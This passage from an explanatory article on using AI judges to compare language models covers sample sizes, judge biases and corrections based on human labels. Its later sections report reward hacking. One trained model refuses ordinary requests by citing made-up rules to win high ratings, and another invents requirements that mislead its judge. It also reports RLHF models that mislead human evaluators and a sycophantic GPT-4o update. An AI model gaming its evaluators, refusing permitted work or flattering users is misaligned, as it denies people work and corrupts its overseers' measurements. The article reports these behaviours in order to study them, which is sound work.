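The same principle applies to tests with right and wrong answers. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive a method for estimating the gap in accuracy between two models from their difference on each question, which is 1, 0 or −1. They note that this can be more efficient than estimating the two accuracies separately and subtracting. Pairing helps when the models tend to succeed on the same prompts. If one did well mainly where the other did badly, the paired margin of error would still be the correct one, though it would be larger than the ordinary one.

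### How many prompts a small lead requires

Before an evaluation, developers can calculate how many prompts they need to detect a lead of a given size. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this for two models that have both faced the same anchor. They assumed that the better model leads on 55% of informative prompts, and required an 80% chance of detecting this, with at most a 5% chance of declaring a lead when there is none. The number of informative prompts is then

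$$\left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 617$$

The first term in the numerator limits the chance of a false alarm, and the second limits the chance of missing a real lead. The denominator is the lead, measured from 50%. Because it is squared, detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

To get the total, they divided by the share of prompts that are informative.

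| Better model leads on | Informative prompts needed | All prompts, o3 Mini as anchor | All prompts, o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

With its 750 prompts, Arena-Hard-v2.0 can reliably detect a lead of about 57% or more with o3 as the anchor, and about 56% or more with o3 Mini. A lead of 55% is too small to detect reliably with either. A better anchor therefore makes the benchmark only slightly more sensitive, and telling close competitors apart takes more prompts.

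Some of the assumptions are optimistic. The calculation uses a one-sided test, which suits developers who only want to know whether one particular model is better. If either model might be better, a two-sided test needs about 783 informative prompts instead of 617. The totals also assume an average share of informative prompts, but the share varies from pair to pair.

A test that takes the size of each win into account needs fewer prompts. In the researchers' simulation with an average anchor, a test that distinguishes slight wins from clear ones needed about 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the simpler test. If two models are compared directly instead of through an anchor, every prompt that doesn't end in a tie counts, so 750 prompts are enough to detect a 55% win rate as long as ties stay below about 18%.

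### When the results go in a circle

Ranking models by an anchor assumes *transitivity*: if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A should also beat B. This can fail even with a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of three kinds of prompts, and the judge always ranks three models as follows:

| Prompts | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | B | C |
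| Letters | B | C | A |
| Medical advice | C | A | B |

The choice of anchor can change which model ranks first. For example, if A beats B on two thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds, then with B as the anchor, A has a win rate of 67% and C has 33%, so the ranking is A, B, C. The ranking is B, C, A with C as the anchor, and C, A, B with A as the anchor.

A circle can also arise on a single prompt if the judge compares different pairs on different qualities. Given three explanations of the moon illusion, it might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter.

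Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 that found such circles in AI judges' preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* showed that the judges' preferences were not transitive and that rankings therefore depended on the anchor. *TrustJudge* also found violations of transitivity. Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent verdicts with two Llama judges, which is consistent with these results.

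Some circles are noise. If three responses are equally good and the judge picks the winner of each pair at random, two of the eight possible outcomes are circles, so a circle appears a quarter of the time. Judging the same pairs again would help show whether a circle is stable.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that transitivity fails on individual prompts but argue that it holds well enough on average, because the circles partly cancel out over hundreds of prompts. The close match between the full ranking and those from good anchors supports this, and Jansen's results are consistent with it. His Bradley-Terry scores, which cannot represent a circle, predict all 15 win rates in the table of tuned and untuned models to within 5 points, less than the margin of error for 100 questions. This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, since nine adjustable scores can fit 15 results fairly easily.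 Averaging also doesn't remove a circle like the one in the example, where the models have different strengths.

Researchers have proposed replacing the fixed anchor with direct comparisons between models, chosen as the evaluation goes along. *Arena-Lite* (2025), for instance, uses a knockout tournament, which needs only 21 matches for 22 models instead of the 231 needed to compare every pair. But if the preferences form a real circle, the draw decides the winner. In the example, if A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.

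Comparing all pairs takes more work, and it reveals the circle only if the developers look at the individual win rates. A Bradley-Terry model would give A, B and C the same score, so the developers could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter which one they use. Separate win rates for each kind of prompt are more helpful here because they show that A is the best choice for mathematics, B for letters and C for medical advice.

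## Errors of the judge and how to correct for them

A larger sample doesn't remove a judge's bias, but developers can reduce some biases by changing how they question the judge. They can also correct the win rate afterwards if they know how often the judge is wrong.

### Position

An AI judge reads the prompt and both responses as one text, so its verdict can depend on the order as well as the content. A simple way to describe this is to add a constant to the Bradley-Terry formula:

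$$P(\text{first over second}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d + b)}}$$

Here $d$ is how much better the first response seems to the judge, and $b$ is the judge's preference for the first position, negative if it favors the second. With $b = 1$, the judge picks the first of two equally good responses 73% of the time. If the second response is better by 3, the judge still picks the first 12% of the time. Position should therefore matter most when the responses are close in quality, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* found this in comparisons of texts that people had already ranked.

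Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They showed each pair of answers from MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Asking a judge the same question again does not reveal this bias, since Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 across repeated runs.

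Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, which may have made some of them look worse. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen 3 4B kept its verdict after the order of the answers was swapped 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without.

Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from even on MT-Bench. But on a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs on which Haiku's verdict changed with the order. In 794 of these pairs it chose the summary shown second both times, and in one it chose the summary shown first both times. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself after a swap on 55.6% of pairs in one of two datasets of long texts. Developers should therefore measure the bias on their own prompts.

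Averaging the verdicts over both orders keeps position bias from favoring either model, but it cannot recover differences that the judge missed, so a strong bias still pulls win rates toward 50%. Suppose one response is better by 1 and the judge has a strong position bias of $b = 3$. The judge picks the better response 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, compared with 73% for a judge without the bias.

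Similarly, a judge giving ratings may favor a score because of its place in the list of options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) corrects for this by asking the judge several times with the options in different orders, so that each score appears equally often in each place.

### Length and formatting

Longer responses often contain more information, and lists often make a response easier to follow. A judge may learn to treat length and lists as signs of quality, even when the extra text is padding.

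Early AI judges were very sensitive to length. For *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the AlpacaEval prompts either concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo then judged these responses against its ordinary ones. The concise responses had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%.

Newer judges may be less sensitive to length. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they caution that they used only one judging prompt. A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased, because an unbiased judge should somewhat favor longer responses if they are better on average in that test.

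In a more direct test, Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the wrong responses in pairs with a verifiable answer. Qwen 3 4B's verdicts were consistent in 74% of cases without reasoning and 83% with it, so padding could mislead this small judge even with reasoning.

### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length, because people showed a preference for longer responses similar to the judge's. But once it became a popular leaderboard, developers could raise their models' rank by making them wordier. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a *length-controlled win rate*, which estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as the reference model's.

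They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation, it predicts that the evaluated model wins on prompt $x$ with probability

$$P = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

- $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the reference model.
- $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the verdict. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences.
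- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the reference model, estimated from all the models on the leaderboard, and $\psi$ is how much this difficulty affects the comparison.

They then set $\Delta$ to zero, keep everything else the same, and average the predictions over all 805 prompts. Suppose the first and third terms add up to −0.4 on some prompt, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the response is one standard deviation longer than the reference model's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the predicted chance of winning is 55%, compared with 40% without the length term.

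The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It worked less well for Claude 2.1, whose win rates for the concise and detailed versions still differed by 12 points, down from 15. The correlation between the ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. One version of GPT-4, which wrote short responses, gained 20 places.

Developers could also try to exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters but kept the good ones that were about as long as the reference model's. The regression then attributed the losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of $\phi$ reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

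The same method can correct for formatting. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding other features to the regression, such as whether a response contains lists, but they tested only length.

The main objection to correcting for length is that a response is sometimes longer because it contains more useful content. Suppose two explanations of the moon illusion are correct, but one also describes how to check it with photographs. A judge may prefer the longer explanation for that extra content. The regression cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of length, so if this happens on many prompts, it attributes some of the preference for useful content to length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users want to compare the models as if their responses were equally long.

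*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no well-defined right length. It also shows that win rates corrected for length still depend on it. Asking one model for shorter or longer responses moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. The paper argues for stating a length limit in the prompt, which tells both the model and the judge what the user wants. Where the prompt sets no limit, developers can report the win rate with and without the length correction.

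### Responses from the judge's own family

A model acting as a judge may favor its own responses, perhaps because they have the wording and structure it would have used. Earlier research reviewed in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) found that models better at recognizing their own responses also favored them more.

A judge can favor its own response without knowing who wrote it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions without seeing which model wrote each one. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding them offers little protection. Removing the grading criteria did not weaken the bias either.

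Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model's responses may deserve to win. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates two kinds of error by comparing the judge's verdicts with more trustworthy ones. Suppose a judge's own responses are better in 70% of pairs. It picks them in 90% of those pairs, but also in 40% of the pairs where they are worse. Its bias is

$$0.3 \times 0.4 - 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.05$$

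The judge therefore gives itself a win rate of 75% instead of 70%. This overall bias is small, even though the judge wrongly favors its own responses in 40% of the pairs they should lose. Some of these mistakes may have nothing to do with self-preference, which developers can test by measuring how often the judge makes the same mistake in favor of other models.

Some judges overrate their own answers, and others underrate them. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 500 Arena-Hard prompts and judge the answers. GLM-4-Flash had a win rate of 34% by its own verdicts but 18% on average across the judges. GPT-4o gave itself 26%, compared with an average of 42%.

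*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favored "student" models trained on data the judges had generated. The bias was stronger for smaller student models and harder to detect on subjective questions. When choosing a judge, developers therefore need to consider which models supplied the training data. Jansen avoided the most obvious form of this problem by using a Gemini model to judge Qwen models trained on Qwen's output.

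A panel of judges from different companies can reduce self-preference, especially if developers ignore each judge's verdicts on models from its own family. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to bring each judge's scores closer to the panel's consensus, without using human labels. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But they warn that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long responses, the method may strengthen it.

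Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose a statistical model that estimates and corrects for position, length, self-preference and each judge's strictness together. They argue that this takes far fewer comparisons than collecting ever more from a biased judge without correcting for bias.

### Correcting the win rate with human labels

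Developers can also correct a win rate without knowing why the judge makes mistakes. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply a formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction needs two numbers, which developers estimate on pairs that people have also judged. *Sensitivity* is how often the judge prefers the aligned model when people do. *Specificity* is how often the judge prefers the reference model when people do. The "true" win rate here is the one people would give.

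The observed win rate includes correctly identified wins and losses that the judge mistakes for wins:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the observed win rate is 60%. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the true rate is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If both values are 0.8, it is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. The table shows how both cases give the same observed result on 100 pairs.

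| | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True wins | 50 | 67 |
| True wins that the judge counts as wins | 45 | 53 |
| True losses that the judge counts as wins | 15 | 7 |
| Observed wins | 60 | 60 |

In the first case, the judge counts 15 of the aligned model's losses as wins and 5 of its wins as losses, so it overstates the model's performance. In the second, it counts 7 losses as wins and 13 wins as losses, so it understates the model's lead.

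If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and above 0.5, its errors pull the measured win rate toward 50% but don't change which model leads. Position bias has this effect when developers balance the order in which the responses appear. A preference for long responses or for responses from the judge's own model family can make sensitivity and specificity unequal, and the wrong model may then lead. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the measured win rate is too high when the true win rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

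Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a random tenth of the pairs to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to measure win rates, and repeated this 100 times. The uncorrected win rates of all six models were biased, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero.

The judge's error rates must also apply to the pairs whose results developers want to correct. Rates estimated on short responses from an earlier model may be wrong for a new model that writes long ones. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses.

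### How many labels the correction needs

The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are estimates. Dividing by a small number magnifies the uncertainty. In both cases above, the denominator is 0.6, so a 3-point error in the observed rate becomes a 5-point error in the corrected rate.

The next table uses the variance formula from Lee and colleagues to show how many human labels give a 95% margin of about 5 points when the observed win rate is 60%. The calculation assumes that people label a random sample of pairs and that the judge has compared so many other pairs that the random error from those comparisons is negligible. The last column is for developers who calculate the win rate from the human labels alone.

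| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected win rate | Labels to correct the judge | Labels without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 50% | 640 | 380 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 67% | 680 | 340 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 62.5% | 220 | 360 |

The correction saves human work only with the most accurate of the three judges. With the other two, developers would get a more precise result by using the same number of labels without the judge. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to be worthwhile. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

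A correction based on few labels can make a ranking worse. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the uncorrected win rates put the six models in exactly the right order in 86% of trials, but the corrected ones did so in 46%. When the researchers used 40% of the pairs to estimate the error rates, the correction raised the share of trials with exactly the right order from 61% to 75%.

Other methods combine the human labels with the judge's verdicts, which can reduce the margin of error. However, Lee and colleagues show that several of these methods become biased if the aligned model's win rate differs between the labeled sample and the main evaluation.

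### What ties change

The formula doesn't account for ties, so it can miss the judge's errors on pairs that people consider equal. Suppose people give the aligned model 35 wins, 35 losses and 30 ties, a win rate of 50% if a tie counts as half a win. The judge agrees with people on every win and loss but always names a winner. On the 30 ties, it picks the longer response, which is the aligned model's in 20 cases, so the observed win rate is 55%. If developers estimate sensitivity and specificity only on pairs with a human winner, both are perfect, and the formula doesn't correct the 5-point error.

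Lee and colleagues extend the correction to more than two verdicts. For wins, losses and ties, developers estimate how often the judge gives each verdict for each human verdict, and solve three equations instead of one. This works only if the judge can call ties. In the example, it never does, so its verdicts could equally well come from 55 wins, 45 losses and no ties.

More categories also require more labels. In a simulation with six categories and 200 labels, the correction made the estimates for the two largest categories more than three times as uncertain.

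Judges and people seem to differ a great deal on ties. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of the pairs for which people named a winner, but its Cohen's κ (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but that alone would give a κ of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from the ties, which the 84.9% leaves out.

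### Estimating reliability without human labels

If several judges compare the same models, their verdicts contain some information about which judges are reliable. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability parameter for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that judge $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ is

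$$\sigma\big(\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)\big)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' scores and $\gamma_k$ is the judge's reliability. If the scores differ by 0.5, a judge with a reliability of 2 prefers the better model 73% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.2 only 52% of the time.

The method finds the scores and reliabilities that make the verdicts most probable. A judge gets a low reliability if its verdicts look random on pairs that the other judges separate clearly, and its verdicts then affect the ranking less. In simulations, treating all judges as equally reliable gave biased scores. More comparisons narrowed the confidence intervals without removing the bias, so the intervals contained the true score less and less often.

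Xu and colleagues also ranked 20 models from Chatbot Arena with ten AI judges. The new ranking correlated at 0.996 with the human one, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. It moved GPT-4 from third place to first, as they had expected. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the runner-up, Claude-v1, scored 0.725, far too close to tell them apart. The confidence intervals were 5.4% narrower on average, but the scores also covered a range about a third smaller, so the method did not separate the models more clearly.

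Reliability in this sense means agreement with the overall pattern of verdicts. If nine of ten judges favor long responses, models that write long responses get high scores, and the one judge that ignores length looks unreliable. The statistical model also has no term for self-preference. Developers still need some human labels to detect an error that most judges share.

### What the human labels are worth

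Correcting a judge to match human labels relies on the labels being right, but people often disagree. The labelers who supplied training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. Lee and colleagues assume that people don't disagree, or that developers have a rule for settling disagreements.

The rule for labeling each pair of responses can greatly change the win rate. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of people prefer the aligned model's response. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, the aligned model's win rate is 60%. If a large group votes on each pair and the majority decides, the win rate is 100%. People's opinions are the same in both cases, but the first win rate is the chance that a random person prefers the aligned model's response, while the second is the share of prompts on which most people prefer it.

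Correcting a win rate for judge errors can change what it measures without making it more accurate. Suppose a judge always picks the response that most people prefer, which is the aligned model's on 60% of prompts, and single labelers agree with the majority 84% of the time, roughly as in the InstructGPT data. Measured against single labels, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.78, although it never disagrees with the majority. Correcting for these error rates lowers the win rate to 57%, which is what single labelers would give on average. If developers want to know what the majority prefers, they should report the uncorrected 60%, or collect several labels per pair and use the majority verdict to estimate the error rates.

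Averaging over people can also hide differences between groups. If experts prefer one model and beginners the other, an overall win rate of 50% describes neither group. Developers can report a separate win rate for each group, but they then need enough labels from each group to correct its win rate for the judge's errors.

Human labels also contain some of the biases that developers want to remove from the judge. Dubois and colleagues compare their leaderboard with Chatbot Arena, which they call a "silver standard" because its users may focus on superficial features. If people favor longer responses, correcting the judge toward their labels restores the preference that the length-controlled win rate removes. Developers have to decide whether to predict what people will choose or to measure quality in some narrower sense.

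For factual questions, correctness is a better standard than human preference. Norman and colleagues also tested their judges on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench. Correcting a judge toward human labels helps with factual questions only if the labelers have checked the facts.

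## When the model has learned to please the judge

A judge's error rates on labeled pairs may not hold for a model trained to score well with that judge or a similar one. Such a model learns to write what the judge rates highly, including things the judge rates highly by mistake.

Suppose an aligned model explains things no better than its reference model but sounds more confident, and the judge's preference for confidence adds one point to the aligned model's Bradley-Terry score. The aligned model wins 73% of comparisons, as it would if its explanations had improved by one point and its tone hadn't changed. Developers could tell these cases apart with a judge who doesn't care about confidence, because the win rate would be 50% if only the tone had changed. But with a judge who has half the original bias, the win rate would be 62%, which developers could easily mistake for confirmation that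 the explanations had improved.

This problem is why Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 about evaluating a model with the labelers whose judgments trained it. Their labelers were an imperfect guide to quality. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46% of the time.

These labelers preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source. A crude reference like this is easy to add, and here it showed that the models had learned less than their wins over human writers suggested.

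### Training against AI judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests how well AI judges work as a source of rewards. The researchers used ratings from 0 to 9 by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, as their measure of true quality. They instructed this "gold-standard" judge to put the most weight on whether a response followed the user's request, and to treat any response written to obtain a high score as very poor.

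The researchers trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce about 164,000 of the gold standard's ratings. Some of these judges gave a rating immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of those had also learned from the gold standard's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models. The gold standard rated the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

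Training with judges that did not reason led to ordinary over-optimization. Most of the trained models eventually got the highest possible rating from their own judge, while their ratings from the gold standard fell. A larger judge raised the peak in gold-standard ratings and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold standard's ratings also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. From the ratings alone, reasoning judges would appear to solve the problem.

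But when the researchers read roughly 100 of the trained Llama model's responses, they found the same strategy in all of them. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, for example, the model refused, cited a made-up rule against such requests, and added text praising its own refusal. The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted the made-up rule and gave the refusal a 9. It still missed the trick after the researchers changed the judging instructions several times to target it.

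### Why the gold standard failed too

The researchers varied the judges to find out why some produced models that also did well by the gold standard. The table shows how closely each judge's ratings agreed with the gold standard's on ordinary responses, where 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used for training | Agreement | Gold standard's ratings of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
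| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from the gold standard | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, not trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

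Agreement on ordinary responses did not predict the outcome. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results. The amount of reasoning also mattered. An 8B judge that learned from short reasoning, about 43 tokens per rating, led to worse over-optimization than one that used about 200. Neither did as well on average as the judge in the last row, which used almost 1,000.

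The researchers take this as evidence that detailed supervision of the judge's reasoning is important. A less encouraging explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold standard may also pick up its weaknesses, so responses that fool the small judge also fool the large one. The other judges had their own weaknesses, and the gold standard could recognize responses that exploited them.

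### The same trick on a public benchmark

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. The researchers tested the Llama model on Arena-Hard-v2.0, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a reference model, which is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for difficult requests. The benchmark adjusts the resulting win rates for style. The researchers also trained a second Llama model with a reasoning judge that compared responses instead of rating them.

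| Model | Creative writing | Difficult requests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that compares | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that rates | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

A small model from 2024 thus placed next to some of the strongest models of 2025. The model trained with direct comparisons also wrote text aimed at the judge, making up extra requirements that only its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and marked the other response down. Without the style adjustment, the model's win rates were 99.2% and 97.2%.

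The confidence intervals do not include the judge's bias, so the problem was not visible in them. They extend only about 2 points on either side of the figures in the table, and half a point on either side of the unadjusted figures.

The experiments don't show how many judges the trick would fool. OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share weaknesses. The experiments did not use Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge. The models trained from the two Qwen starting models did worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama model, so success with one judge does not always carry over to another.

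### People who approve wrong answers

A person would notice at once that a refusal is not an essay, but people miss errors too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes errors harder to spot, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

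For the reading task, they trained Llama-2-7B with two reward models, one based on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on people's verdicts about similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded a different model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people checking programs in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. Experienced evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

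| Task | Change in approval | Wrong responses approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than guessing. They were no less careful with the trained model's programs than with the untrained model's, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

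On the reading task, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but typically failed the evaluators' first test.

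### A dispute about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what these results show about normal training. They found that the code cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens, although the full passages average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all. In repeated runs, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

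Under these conditions, training can make a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer Llama model that could read the whole passage, and a reward model that also saw the passage. They also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they truncated the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy was barely better than chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Truncation was therefore not the only reason for the original result.

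Their objection is limited because they repeated only one of the three experiments and did not ask people to judge the new model's answers. It is also weaker for the programming experiment, where the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. The original paper's first author told them that reward models had no access to the passage because human judges in earlier work had not seen all of it either, although those judges had other information to help them.

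The human results still show that people can become worse at spotting a model's errors after it has trained for approval, but they give little evidence of how often normal preference training causes this. The risk is probably greatest where the reward model cannot check the facts, since sounding right is then the easiest way to get a higher reward.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language instead of wrong answers. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from the evaluator, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. But in conversations about products, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

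### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Commercial developers can run into the same problem. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

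According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version to see how they react. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test before the launch measured sycophancy specifically. The company chose to trust the positive results from users over the testers' impressions.

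The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also uses these ratings in its A/B tests, along with users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons, so users' judgments helped both to train the model and to evaluate it. If users tend to reward agreement, training makes the model more agreeable, and its test results then improve.

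This is the company's own early assessment, and it does not give the size of each effect. Several changes had looked beneficial separately and may have caused the problem only when combined. But the case does not depend on an artificial experiment, and even Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading models in practice. They distinguish this from training on the judgments of paid annotators, who have less reason to reward flattery because the conversation is not about them.

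### What preference comparisons leave out

Even an unbiased judge may miss a serious fault if it is too rare to appear in the test responses. If a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 responses, a test with 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval, has a 92% chance of containing no example. In a popular product, the fault would still affect many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user received one response a week, about 50,000 of those responses would contain dangerous advice.

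To be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in 10,000 responses, developers need to check about 30,000 responses without finding it. Searching for the fault with prompts designed to provoke it is more efficient.

Other faults appear in the responses, but the judge cannot recognize them. If the aligned model cites a source that doesn't exist and the judge doesn't look it up, the citation may even help the model win.

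Tests also provide little evidence about situations their prompts don't cover. Comparisons usually involve one response or a short conversation, while some effects build up over weeks. In its first statement about GPT-4o, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People can also start using a product differently. OpenAI noted that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier and had not been a main focus of its testing.

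### An unrelated judge

Using a different judge for the final comparison can reveal that a model has learned to please its training judge, but it does not always do so. When gpt-oss-120b evaluated models trained with judges that did not reason, its ratings fell while the training judges' ratings rose. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor GPT-4.1 exposed the problem in models trained with reasoning judges. A lower score from a separate judge is therefore a useful warning, but a high score is weaker evidence that the problem is absent.

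A separate judge is more useful if it doesn't share the weakness that the model learned to exploit in the critic. A human judge would immediately notice the refusals of a model trained on AI verdicts, but another person in a hurry would be a poor choice for judging a model trained to convince hurried people. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* suggests using several judges and training them on attempts to deceive them, but tests neither idea.

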